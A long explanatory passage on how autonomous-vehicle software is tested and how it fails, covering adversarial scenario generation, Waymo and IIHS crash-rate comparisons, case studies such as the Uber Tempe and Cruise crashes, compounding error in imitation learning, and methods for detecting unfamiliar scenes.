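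Each round goes roughly as follows:

1. The attacker proposes several paths for another road user in a scene.
2. A quick calculation estimates the defender's score against each path, using the defender's recent driving in the same scene. This avoids a full simulation for every proposal.
3. The program selects a path at random, with a strong preference for those that give the defender a low score.
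4. The attacker compares pairs of its proposals and learns to produce more like the one that hurt the defender more. A penalty keeps it from straying too far from ordinary traffic.
5. The defender practises against the updated attacker, and the process repeats.

In step 3, the program chooses each path with a probability proportional to *e^(−J/τ)*, where *J* is the defender's estimated score on that path and *τ* controls how strongly the program favors low scores. Suppose that three paths would leave the defender with scores of 10, 5 and 0. With *τ* = 5, the program chooses them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. With *τ* = 1, it chooses the path with a score of 0 more than 99% of the time, so the defender faces less variety.

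Earlier methods typically looked only for collisions and trained the driving program on a fixed set of hard scenes. ADV-0 can also find scenes in which the car runs off the road or gets stuck, and the attacker that creates these scenes keeps changing as the driving program improves. The paper reports that ADV-0 exposed varied failures and made driving programs better at handling dangerous scenes they had not practised. It also proves a lower bound on the driving program's performance in other traffic, provided that this traffic is not too different from ordinary traffic.

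This should help with aggressive cut-ins, but it would probably not have found the fault on Interstate 280, even if a simulated patrol car had woven across the lanes. A defender that slipped past the patrol car without touching anything would have scored well, because it would have made good progress along its route and stayed on the road. The manoeuvre would have counted as a failure only if someone had included obedience to the police in the score. Automated search can add scenes to the list, but people still have to define the right behaviour.

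Generative simulators extend the list in another way, by using trained networks to produce new video of driving instead of assembling a scene from hand-built objects. Wayve presented an early one, GAIA-1, in 2023. It has more than nine billion adjustable numbers and was trained on about 4,700 hours of driving in London. An engineer gives it video, a text description or a movement of the car, and it predicts the camera's next images, one frame at a time. Its successor, GAIA-2, generates video for several cameras at once and gives engineers more direct control over the weather and the positions of other vehicles.

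Such a model can turn a dry street into a wet one without anyone building the puddles by hand, but it too learns from a sample. At an assumed average of 15 mph, 4,700 hours of recordings cover about 70,000 miles, so they might well not include an event that occurs once per 100,000 miles. The model can still combine things it has seen into something new, and an engineer can request a scene it has never seen. It is then hard to know whether the result is faithful, because there is no recording to compare it with. For example, a simulated patrol car might look convincing but not move as an officer would drive it, and the simulation would then be of little use.

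### Known and unknown hazards

The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken. The sensors and computers work as designed, but the design is not good enough for the situation, or a person misuses the system in a way that the developer could have foreseen. The standard sorts scenarios into four areas:

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
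| Known | Area 1: the developer knows the scenario and the car handles it | Area 2: the developer knows that the car can cause harm in it |
| Unknown | Area 4: the car would handle it, but nobody has checked | Area 3: the car can cause harm in it, and nobody knows yet |

Testing makes unknown scenarios known. When engineers discover a hazardous one, it moves from area 3 (unknown and hazardous) to area 2 (known and hazardous), and they can then repair the software or restrict where the car drives. Closed courses and catalogues contain only scenarios that somebody already knows, so they are good for checking area 2 but by themselves reveal very little about area 3. Driving on public roads, varying scenarios at random and using programs such as ADV-0 are more likely to reveal unexpected scenarios.

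Nobody can measure area 3 directly, but a developer can record how often its cars meet a new kind of problem. A falling rate is some evidence that fewer unknown problems remain. The standard calls for an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It doesn't require area 3 to be empty, which nobody could demonstrate.

"Known" here means known to the developer, so a traffic break does not count as known just because California's patrol officers are familiar with it. Waymo had worked with the highway patrol on freeway protocols, so it may have known about traffic breaks before November and wrongly placed them in area 1. Freeway construction zones were certainly in area 2 by May 2026, when Waymo stopped its freeway rides because of them. According to the Los Angeles Times, three of its cars later entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame.

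### Crash rates compared with those of human drivers

Waymo has a good crash record despite these failures. The largest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers to date was published in 2025 by Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo. It covers 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* gives its main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections.

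Waymo has since extended the comparison to the 271.3 million miles driven through June 2026. On its website, it reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, which works out to about three of these serious crashes instead of about 58. The company calculates the human rate from police records in the same cities, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For injury crashes overall, it also raises the human rate to account for unreported crashes.

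The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. It covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Until June 2025, operators had to report even trivial bumps to the federal government, while people report only about half of their crashes to the police, so the two sets of records are not directly comparable. The researchers therefore read the account of every incident and counted only those they judged a reasonable person would have reported. This left 64 crashes for driverless Waymos, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. The Waymo rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

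Insurance claims do not depend on crashes being reported to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis by Di Lillo and colleagues, from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, of claims over 25.3 million miles of autonomous driving. Property damage claims were 86% less frequent than for recent cars with modern driver assistance, and injury claims were 90% less frequent.

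| Comparison | Carried out by | Miles | Human benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues (peer-reviewed) | Waymo | 56.7 million | Police-reported crashes in the same cities, adjusted for where the cars drive | 85% fewer suspected serious injuries |
| Waymo | Waymo | 271.3 million | The same | 82% fewer injury crashes |
| Teoh and colleagues (preprint) | IIHS | About 50 million | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas | 68% fewer crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes |
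| Di Lillo and colleagues | Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Insurance claims | 88% fewer claims for property damage, 92% fewer for injuries |

Waymo and the IIHS researchers report similar overall reductions in injury crashes, even though they use very different human benchmarks. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and the IIHS researchers put it at 1.27. Adjustments for busy streets and unreported injuries probably explain much of the gap, along with differences in the area covered. The choice of benchmark matters more for individual cities. The IIHS researchers found only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds in San Francisco, and in Austin they found a crash rate slightly above that of human drivers, though based on very few crashes.

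Teoh and colleagues found that about half of the Waymos in these crashes had nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint covering all the companies that file federal reports, estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash causes an injury. The empty cars do not explain the lower number of crashes. The IIHS comparison includes only three Waymo crashes with cyclists, too few to show whether the cars do better or worse than human drivers.

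The companies also write the crash accounts that much of this research depends on. Jang had a language model read them and checked its answers against the recorded points of contact on the vehicles. The contact points indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other one in 26 crashes, but the model's answers matched in only 7 of them. The IIHS researchers read the same kind of account themselves, so their finding that Waymos rarely strike other vehicles may be somewhat too favorable. Jang's own estimate relies on the contact points, and it still shows automated vehicles striking the other vehicle in rear-end crashes far less often than human drivers do.

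None of this removes the overall advantage. The IIHS has no obvious interest in favoring Waymo, and its president, David Harkey, says in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers". Teoh and colleagues add that a lower crash rate does not by itself make a service safe, since the human average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive.

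### How a good average can hide a repeated failure

Suppose a fleet mishandles every traffic break it meets. Suppose also, as before, that it meets one every 100,000 miles, and that one mishandled break in 100 ends in a crash. This adds one crash per 10 million miles, or 0.1 per million, which would raise a crash rate of 1.28 per million miles to 1.38. The reduction relative to the human rate of 4.06 would fall from 68% to 66%. That change is much smaller than the uncertainty in the IIHS figure, so nobody could tell from the crash rate that the cars mishandle every traffic break.

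The actual incidents would have had even less effect on crash statistics. Waymo says the construction-zone encounters on Route 101 involved no collisions or injuries, and there are no reports of a collision in the traffic break, so the statistics would not include them. Even a freeway crash would have been left out, because Waymo's website compares only crashes on surface streets and the IIHS excluded freeways, where Waymo was not yet driving without a person at the wheel.

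An average over past miles can also hide the risk that many cars will fail at once. Human drivers mostly misread situations one at a time, for their own reasons, but cars on the same software release share the same gaps, so a flood or a large police operation could make many of them fail within an hour. The average does not reflect this risk if nothing similar happened during those miles.

The crash record is good evidence that Waymo's cars are less likely than an average human driver to crash on an ordinary trip on these cities' surface streets, and it supports letting the service continue there. But it can't show whether the cars will stay behind a line of patrol cars on a freeway. A few staged traffic breaks would be better evidence of that than another 50 million miles on city streets.

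The failures are a good reason to keep the cars out of the situation until someone shows that they can handle it. But the failures do not show that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers overall, and a Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. The DMV's order fits both kinds of evidence, since it closed the freeways to Waymo and left the surface streets open.

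## How an unfamiliar scene leads to a wrong manoeuvre

A gap in a vehicle's preparation causes harm only when some step between the sensors and the steering produces a wrong result. The software may misjudge what an object is, lose track of something it had detected, choose a bad response to a danger it has recognised, or make matters worse while trying to stop. All four errors have happened on American roads, in cars from three companies.

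### A label that kept changing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's own automated driving system, and a test operator sat at the wheel. The NTSB's report of November 2019 reconstructs how the software labelled Herzberg and where it expected her to go:

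| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the Volvo's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the Volvo's |
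| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the Volvo's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane |

To predict where an object will be, the software needs its speed and direction, which it works out from at least two positions. Each time the label changed, Uber's software treated Herzberg as a new object and discarded her earlier positions. Without a speed for her, it assumed she was standing still. When a label lasted long enough for the software to build a new track, the label itself led to a wrong prediction. Vehicles and bicycles usually follow their lane, so when the software labelled her as one of these, it expected her to travel along the lane beside the Volvo's, but she was walking across it.

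The sensors supplied the woman's position for more than five seconds. At a walking speed of about 1.4 metres a second, two positions a second apart would have been enough to show that she was heading for the Volvo's lane. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and the NTSB found that its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. A person, a bicycle and a road are all familiar, but the combination was new, and the software kept switching between labels that each fitted only part of it.

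At 44 mph, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the most that Uber's system allowed, needs about 28 metres to stop, so it must start braking at least 1.4 seconds before it would reach an obstacle. The software did not place Herzberg directly in the Volvo's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, which was slightly too late to stop but early enough to slow down. But Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking to avoid reacting to false alarms, and it relied on the operator, who had been looking at her phone, to step in. The Volvo hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

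The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor, so the changing label is only part of the explanation. Uber later altered the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. The fix is fairly simple, and the same fault would be surprising in a car carrying passengers in 2026.

### An officer hidden by traffic

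Deciding what a car should keep in memory is harder when it has to remember an instruction. On 8 May 2026, a driverless Waymo came to an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. The fullest public account is AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a post on a car-enthusiast site that summarises Waymo's filing for recall 26E087. The car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Cross traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection appeared clear, and the car moved off and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

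AutoSpies is not a strong source, but its account broadly matches a Reuters report. According to that report, published in The Straits Times as *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer.

Waymo probably described this crash in a report it sent to NHTSA the same month, although the public copy omits the day. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces the report. A Waymo Jaguar with nobody at the wheel was heading west in Austin, Texas, at 10:01 on a cloudy morning. It stopped at an intersection with police officers in it, waited for the cross traffic to clear, and entered. One of the officers had just directed a southbound car into the intersection. The Waymo slowed to yield, but the two cars collided. The report gives the Waymo's speed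 as 8 mph. Nobody reported an injury, and both cars were towed.

If the two accounts describe the same crash, Waymo's account in May did not mention that an officer had told the car to stop or that the car had lost sight of the officer. Without those details, the crash looks like an ordinary misjudgement of a gap in traffic.

Waymo has not explained how its software stores a hand signal. A tracking program generally estimates the position of a hidden object by extending its last known path. A cyclist who disappears behind a van at 5 metres a second should be about 10 metres further along after two seconds. The estimate becomes less certain over time, so the program eventually deletes it. Otherwise the car would keep braking for cyclists who had turned off long ago.

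A police officer's order to stop still applies when the officer is hidden from view. It remains in force until the officer cancels it, a colleague takes over or the police leave. If the software ties the order to its track of the officer, it may delete the order when it deletes the track. To use invented figures, suppose it deletes a hidden person's track after three seconds, and a 20-metre truck crosses in front of the officer at 10 mph. The truck takes about four and a half seconds to pass, so the car may already be moving when the officer is visible again.

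The formula for a trained network, *y = f(x; θ)*, leaves out the car's short-term memory, *m*:

*y = f(x, m; θ)*

When the officer is out of sight, the sensor data *x* are almost the same as at any other clear intersection. The vehicle can tell the two situations apart only by *m*, and if *m* no longer contains the order, the vehicle drives on as it normally would.

Keeping the order for a full minute would solve the problem with the truck, but if the officer walked away while hidden, the car would block traffic at an open intersection. A better rule would keep the order until the officer reappears or other cars in the same queue start to move. This requires the software to connect other drivers' behaviour with an officer it can't currently detect, which human drivers do without much thought.

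The cars in the school-bus recall also stopped correctly and set off again too early, though Waymo's filing to NHTSA suggests the cause may have been quite different.

According to AutoSpies, Waymo began sending out an update for the hand-signal fault in mid-September, four months after the crash. It finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times. The update concerned manual traffic control at intersections, so there is little reason to think it would have helped with the traffic break on Interstate 280.

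### How a planner chooses the cheapest path

The planner can choose the wrong path even when it has an accurate description of the scene. It picks the candidate path with the lowest total penalty, and the car follows that path for only a fraction of a second before the planner chooses again from new sensor data.

The planner returns the candidate path with the lowest total, even when all the candidates are bad. Unless engineers have added a separate check for unfamiliar input, the chosen path looks like any other.

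Here is an invented example. Cones close a car's lane on a freeway, and there is no gap in the lane beside it. The car can stop in front of the cones, or cross them and carry on in the closed lane. Each path receives a score for each kind of penalty, and the planner multiplies the scores by the weights:

| Penalty | Weight | Stop | Cross the cones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | *a* = 4 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 |
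| Rule-breaking | *b* = 1 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Delay | *c* = 1 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Discomfort | *d* = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| **Total** | | **8** | **5** |

Stopping on a freeway has the higher collision risk because another vehicle may hit the car from behind. The closed lane appears safer because the sensors have not yet detected any workers in it. The planner compares 8 with 5, and the car enters the closed lane.

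To make the car stop, engineers have to change a weight so that stopping has the lower total. Reducing *c* is not enough, because the two paths would tie at 5 even with *c* at zero. Changing *a* can't help, since stopping has both the higher collision score and the higher total for everything else. Discomfort is the same on both paths, so its weight makes no difference. That leaves *b*. The total for crossing the cones is 3 + 2*b*, so *b* has to rise above 2.5. If engineers set it to 3, the total for crossing is 9 and the car stops.

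But *b* applies everywhere the car drives. Suppose a delivery van blocks a narrow street, and the car can either wait at a cost of 4 or cross a solid line at a cost of 2 + *b*. Crossing costs 3 with the old weight, so the car goes round the van. It costs 5 with the new weight, so the car waits, possibly for a long time. The change could also make the car slower to cross a line to let an ambulance through.

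Engineers could instead raise the rule-breaking score for entering a coned-off lane from 2 to 6 and leave the weight unchanged. The total for crossing the cones would then also be 9, and the car would still go round the van. This works only if the perception system recognises the cones as a closure rather than a few stray objects on the road. A flat ban on crossing cones would prevent the car from following construction workers' directions when they wave traffic through, as they sometimes do.

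A learned planner may have no single number for an engineer to change, but the difficulty can be similar. Waymo told NHTSA that one possible cause of the construction-zone failures was a misplaced priority, which would be a fault of this kind.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, during extreme weather in San Antonio, Texas, an empty Waymo drove into a flooded lane on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that there were no injuries. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The sensors and perception software had therefore picked up the danger in time for the car to react, but the car wrongly slowed down and kept going.

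Slowing down is a reasonable response to many hazards, such as fog, a wet surface or a child near the kerb, because a slower car can stop sooner. It does much less to make deep water safe. The US National Weather Service warns that a foot of rushing water can carry away most cars, and a car that enters such water slowly is still exposed to the current. Cameras and lidar mostly detect the water's surface, so the software may have only a rough estimate of the depth.

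Waymo describes a defect that affects faster roads, where the car may slow down but not stop. It left the form's section on the cause blank. One possible explanation is that the planner weighed an uncertain flood against the known danger of stopping in a fast lane. Suppose that *p* is the probability that the water is too deep, that driving into deep water costs 100, and that stopping costs *S*. The planner should then stop the car only if:

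*100 × p > S*

With invented values of *S* = 2 on a quiet street and *S* = 8 on a fast road, the car stops at a 2% chance of deep water on the street but only at an 8% chance on the fast road. If *p* is 5%, it stops on the street and keeps driving on the fast road. The result would look like the defect in the filing. It would also be a poor trade-off, because losing control in deep water is more dangerous at higher speed, so the penalty assigned to driving on should have risen as well.

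The fault could equally have been simpler. Perhaps the software had a rule for stopping at floods that did not apply on faster roads, or engineers had tested its response to floods mainly on slow streets. The recall covers systems produced from 17 March 2022 onward, so some cars may have had the fault for years before a flood exposed it.

On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted its fleet to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. All 3,791 affected vehicles had the new limits before Waymo's Safety Board met on 24 April and decided on a recall. The limits probably removed most of the risk, but they would not have helped much with a burst water main on a dry day, because a car that met the water would presumably still have slowed and driven on.

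In a letter dated 11 May 2026, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, NHTSA required Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy. No such report appears to have become public by the end of November 2026.

### When one mistake leads to another

A driving model that learns by imitation is also vulnerable to what researchers call compounding error. Its training examples come from people who mostly drive well, so few of them show what to do in positions that good drivers rarely reach. If the model makes a mistake, the car may end up in such a position, where another mistake is more likely. That mistake can take the car still further from the training data.

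Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, then at Carnegie Mellon University, put a limit on the damage in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose that a drive consists of *T* decisions and that each bad decision costs at most 1. Let *ε* be the probability that the model departs from the human driver's choice, averaged over the situations that the human driver meets. If *J(human)* and *J(model)* are the expected total costs of the two drives, then:

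*J(model) ≤ J(human) + T²ε*

The square comes from counting how many decisions a mistake can spoil. Take the simple case in which the chance of a first mistake is at most *ε* at every step. In the worst case, the model never recovers, and every later decision is also wrong. A mistake at the first step then costs *T*, a mistake at the second costs *T* − 1, and so on:

*ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1) ÷ 2*

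This is never more than *T²ε*. If the model always recovered at once, the extra cost would be only about *Tε*.

For example, a model that makes ten decisions a second makes 100 in ten seconds. If *ε* is one in 10,000 and mistakes do not lead to further mistakes, the expected number of mistakes is 0.01. Ross and Bagnell's limit is 1, a hundred times as much. Over twenty seconds, the expected number doubles to 0.02, while the limit quadruples to 4.

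The limit describes the worst case, and everyday driving is much more forgiving. A car that drifts 20 centimetres from the middle of its lane still has a nearly normal view of the road. Human drivers drift too, so the recordings include plenty of small corrections. Compounding error matters more when a mistake takes the car somewhere people rarely drive. Few drivers, if any, get past the patrol cars in a traffic break, so a model trained on human driving would have few examples of what to do on the empty road beyond them.

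Developers have long known about this. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Dean Pomerleau, also at Carnegie Mellon, trained a small network to steer a van by watching a person drive. So that the person would not have to swerve deliberately, he altered the camera images to make the van seem to have drifted off course and paired each image with the steering that would bring it back. In 2018 a Waymo research team found that 30 million examples of human driving were not enough for a model that only imitated them. The team added artificial deviations from the correct path, along with penalties for collisions and leaving the road.

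Another method, which Ross and Bagnell published with Geoffrey Gordon in 2011, lets the model drive and asks an expert what it should have done in each position it reached. Engineers add the answers to the training data and repeat the process. The limit on how much worse the model can do than the expert then grows roughly in proportion to *T* instead of *T²*, provided that an expert could recover easily from the model's mistakes. The method is much easier to use in a simulator than on a public road, where someone would have to let the car make those mistakes first.

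Compounding error still affects recent systems. *SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system with two models already trained on text and images. The first receives a front-camera image, the car's recent speed and heading, and a navigation command. It writes a short description of the scene and an instruction, such as to slow down and move slightly to the right. The second turns the instruction into a path. Both then learned from recorded drives, to which the researchers had automatically added descriptions and instructions.

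Gao and colleagues tested the combination in a simulator on 80 routes with unusual events. They scored each run on how much of the route the car completed, with deductions for traffic violations. The combination averaged 91.91 out of 100, compared with 83.87 for the best earlier system. The largest gain was in construction zones, where the score rose from 62.66 to 96.50.

Some of the failures happened because the system had only a front camera and could not detect vehicles approaching from the side or behind. Others followed a mistake by the system. For instance, it would change lanes too early or too aggressively, which left the car in an unexpected position in traffic, and it might then fail to recover safely. Gao and colleagues think the likely reason is that the training data came mostly from expert demonstrations and contained too little imperfect driving.

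This is the researchers' interpretation, which they did not test by retraining the system with more recoveries. The system can recover from some kinds of trouble: it scored a perfect 100 on five routes where the car lost its grip on the road. General knowledge from text and images evidently helped it choose a manoeuvre in a strange scene, but was less reliable at getting the car out of trouble. The system was also slow, taking 2.51 seconds per decision on the researchers' hardware. They had not tried to speed it up because a simulation can be paused during each decision. A real car at 65 mph would travel about 73 metres in that time.

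### Pulling over after a collision

When a Level 4 system brings the car to a safe stop, it relies on the same perception that may have just failed to choose where and how to stop.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and drove off. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled. The car braked but hit her at about 19 mph and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging the woman underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

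Cruise told NHTSA in a recall filing the following month that its collision detection software had wrongly treated the crash as a side impact. For that type of crash, the system was programmed to pull out of traffic instead of staying put. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the woman's feet and lower legs remained visible in one of the car's side cameras. The software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them after the impact. As in Tempe, the sensors picked up a person whom the software did not keep track of.

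Pulling over makes sense after many minor crashes because it clears the lane for other traffic and ambulances. San Francisco's fire department had complained that summer about driverless cars blocking its engines, so a developer had good reason to avoid leaving cars in the road. A car that always stays where it stopped will also occasionally be somewhere dangerous, such as on a railway crossing. But to move the car safely after a collision, the software must correctly identify what it hit and locate that person or object. This is easy after a simple scrape between two cars, but the software got it wrong in the San Francisco collision.

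The recall covered 950 cars. Cruise estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of at least one such collision. Cruise had driven only about 5 million without a person at the wheel. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

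Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised an impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating. Such a driver could have decided to check before moving the car, even without knowing what kind of collision it was. A driverless car has nobody to get out and look, so the safer response would have been to stay still until someone had checked its cameras remotely.

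## Recognising trouble, stopping and asking a person for help

A human driver who meets a confusing scene will usually notice the confusion, slow down and take a few seconds to work it out. Robotaxi companies employ remote staff to help their cars at such moments. Koopman argues that, outside tightly limited settings, robotaxis would not currently be viable without these helpers, and that remote help works only if the car can detect when it needs to ask, and the helper understands the scene and has enough time and control to deal with it. Helpers also make mistakes, so the system needs a safeguard to stop a wrong answer from causing harm.

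One incident can depend on all four. If each went right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four would go right about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Koopman writes that in a sense every robotaxi incident in the news is a failure of one of them. This is close to true by definition, since almost any bad manoeuvre can be described as a failure to ask for help. The list is still useful because improving one of the four doesn't fix the others. Better software for detecting trouble, for example, doesn't help if the person who should respond has 200 other cars waiting.

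### Knowing when to ask

On 4 July 2026, Rose Peterson was riding through San Francisco in a Waymo when a man ran into the road, put down a firework and lit it. *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), a New York Times article published in The Star, reports that the car drove over the firework as it exploded and kept going until it stalled at another intersection. A person would have known at once that this was not a normal intersection. "This technology struggles to know when it's in a novel situation," Koopman told the newspaper.

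Researchers call an input out-of-distribution if it is unlike the training data, and this includes new combinations of familiar things. A network can be very confident about such an input, partly because of how it calculates confidence. A network that sorts objects into types ends by giving each possible label a score. A formula called softmax then turns the scores *f₁* to *fₖ* into probabilities:

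*probability of label i = e^(fᵢ) ÷ (e^(f₁) + … + e^(fₖ))*

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the network has to divide that total among the labels engineers gave it, even if none of them fits. Training pushes the probability of the correct label toward 1 on the training examples. The usual training method doesn't penalise the network for assigning an equally high probability to a label for something that never appears in those examples.

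The scores can also grow as an input moves away from the training data. Suppose a network classifying a patrol car's behaviour gives a score of 2 to "changing lanes" and 0 to "blocking the road". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 88% and 12%. If the patrol car then weaves more widely than any car in the training data, the same network might give scores of 6 and 0. The probability of "changing lanes" then rises to 99.8%, even though the input is further from the training data.

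In 2019 Matthias Hein and two colleagues proved that a very common type of neural network becomes overconfident about extreme inputs. As almost any input is scaled up, the network's confidence approaches 100%. Camera images have a maximum brightness, so they can't be scaled up indefinitely, and the proof describes a tendency rather than predicting what a car will do in fog. But overconfidence also appears in practice. A few years earlier, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had found that a network trained to read handwritten digits was on average 91% confident about images of random noise.

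### Four ways to detect an unfamiliar scene

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using the probability a network gives its most likely label as a simple warning sign, because it tends to be lower for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. If that probability is only 40%, the car could slow down or request help. This check takes very little computation, but it misses every case in which the network is confidently wrong.

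Weitang Liu and colleagues suggested a different calculation in 2020, the energy score, which uses the same label scores before softmax converts them:

*E(x) = −T × ln(e^(f₁/T) + … + e^(fₖ/T))*

*T* is a setting that engineers often leave at 1. A higher energy means a less familiar input. For example, suppose one object gets scores of 10, 2 and 1 for three labels, and another gets 4, −4 and −5. The differences between the scores are the same, so softmax gives the top label a probability of 99.95% both times. The energies are about −10 and −4. The second object has much weaker support for every label, which raises the energy but doesn't change the probability.

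A third method measures how far the scene lies from the training data. Inside a network, each scene becomes a list of numbers called features. Engineers record the features *z* of the training examples and calculate their average *μ* and their covariance *Σ*, which describes how much the features vary and which of them rise and fall together. The distance of a new scene, known as the Mahalanobis distance, is then:

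*d = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))*

With a single feature, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. With several, it can detect odd combinations. For example, the speed of nearby traffic and the length of empty road ahead of it might have a correlation of 0.9, because fast traffic leaves longer gaps. If both are two standard deviations above average, the distance is about 2. If the gap is still two above but the speed is two below, as in a traffic break, the distance is nearly 9. The method works only if the network's features include something like speed and empty road, which is not guaranteed.

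Engineers can also train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. The networks all learn to match the training examples but may extrapolate differently beyond them. A scene is probably familiar if five networks place a patrol car within 30 centimetres of the same spot two seconds from now, and probably unfamiliar if their predictions are spread across two lanes. However, running five networks takes roughly five times the computing power, and if the training data taught all of them to enter any gap in traffic, they will agree on that path even when it is wrong.

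Researchers have made good progress on the easier cases. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) reviews methods that mark the unfamiliar parts of a road image pixel by pixel. On a standard set of photographs of obstacles, the better methods find 95% of the obstacle pixels while wrongly marking fewer than 1% of the others, and software can ignore those errors when they are scattered specks. However, these tests cover only objects lying on the road. The patrol cars on Interstate 280 were ordinary cars on an ordinary road, so a detector that looks for strange objects could have marked nothing.

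### The false-alarm problem

Each of these methods produces a number, and engineers have to choose the value at which it triggers an alarm. Suppose that one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar. The detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar scenes and raises a false alarm on 1% of the familiar ones, which sounds excellent. In a million scenes, it would produce these results:

| Scene | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
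|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or about 1%, are correct. If a car encounters a new scene every six seconds, it raises about six false alarms an hour. A helper who answers alarms all day will find that nearly all of them are false, and may be slow to notice a real one.

Engineers can make the detector stricter. If cutting false alarms to 0.01% lowers detection to 50%, about one alarm in three is right, but half of the unfamiliar scenes pass without any warning. False alarms are also much easier to measure than detections, because familiar scenes are plentiful, while the 95% detection rate can be measured only on unfamiliar scenes that somebody thought to collect.

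The car could respond to a weak alarm by leaving more room and slowing a little, which does almost no harm if the alarm is false. It could then ask a person for help only if the signal persists or the next manoeuvre is risky. Checking several moments in a row is of limited help, because whatever confused the detector, such as low sun, is probably still there a tenth of a second later.

Passengers sometimes recognise trouble better than the software does. In May 2026 Elliot Slade was in a Waymo that entered a closed freeway lane, swerved through the cones and sped up. The Star reports that he pressed the support button, but nobody answered until the car had left the freeway.

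### What the helper can see

According to a Waymo blog post quoted by Gizmodo, the company's remote staff can tell the car that a lane is closed, ask it to use a particular lane, or propose a path "for the vehicle to consider". The car still drives and brakes itself.

That division of work keeps the car under control if the connection fails, but the helper still joins without having seen what happened earlier. Koopman points out that the live picture may not show the important fact. The car may have passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back. A person lying on the ground may have tripped or been hit by the car, and the right advice depends on which. There could be something under the tyres. A helper might have prevented Cruise's dangerous pull-over after a collision, but only if they had learned what happened in the seconds before.

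A yes-or-no question is quick to answer, but it directs the helper's attention to whatever triggered the request, which may not be what makes the scene dangerous. If a car behind a traffic break sent the question "Is the lane ahead clear?", a helper could look at the empty road beyond the patrol cars and truthfully answer "Yes". An open question such as "What is happening here?" would be safer, and a replay of the previous 15 seconds safer still, but both take more time.

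Local knowledge also helps. Somebody who has driven in California is more likely to recognise a traffic break, although Hogan managed without ever having seen one.

### Time, control and a safe place to stop

Koopman estimates that a helper may need tens of seconds, or longer, to understand a complicated scene. A car at 65 mph covers about 29 metres a second, so it travels about 580 metres during a 20-second wait. If it instead brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, from the moment it asks for help, it stops in a freeway lane after about 15 seconds and 210 metres, about five seconds before the advice arrives.

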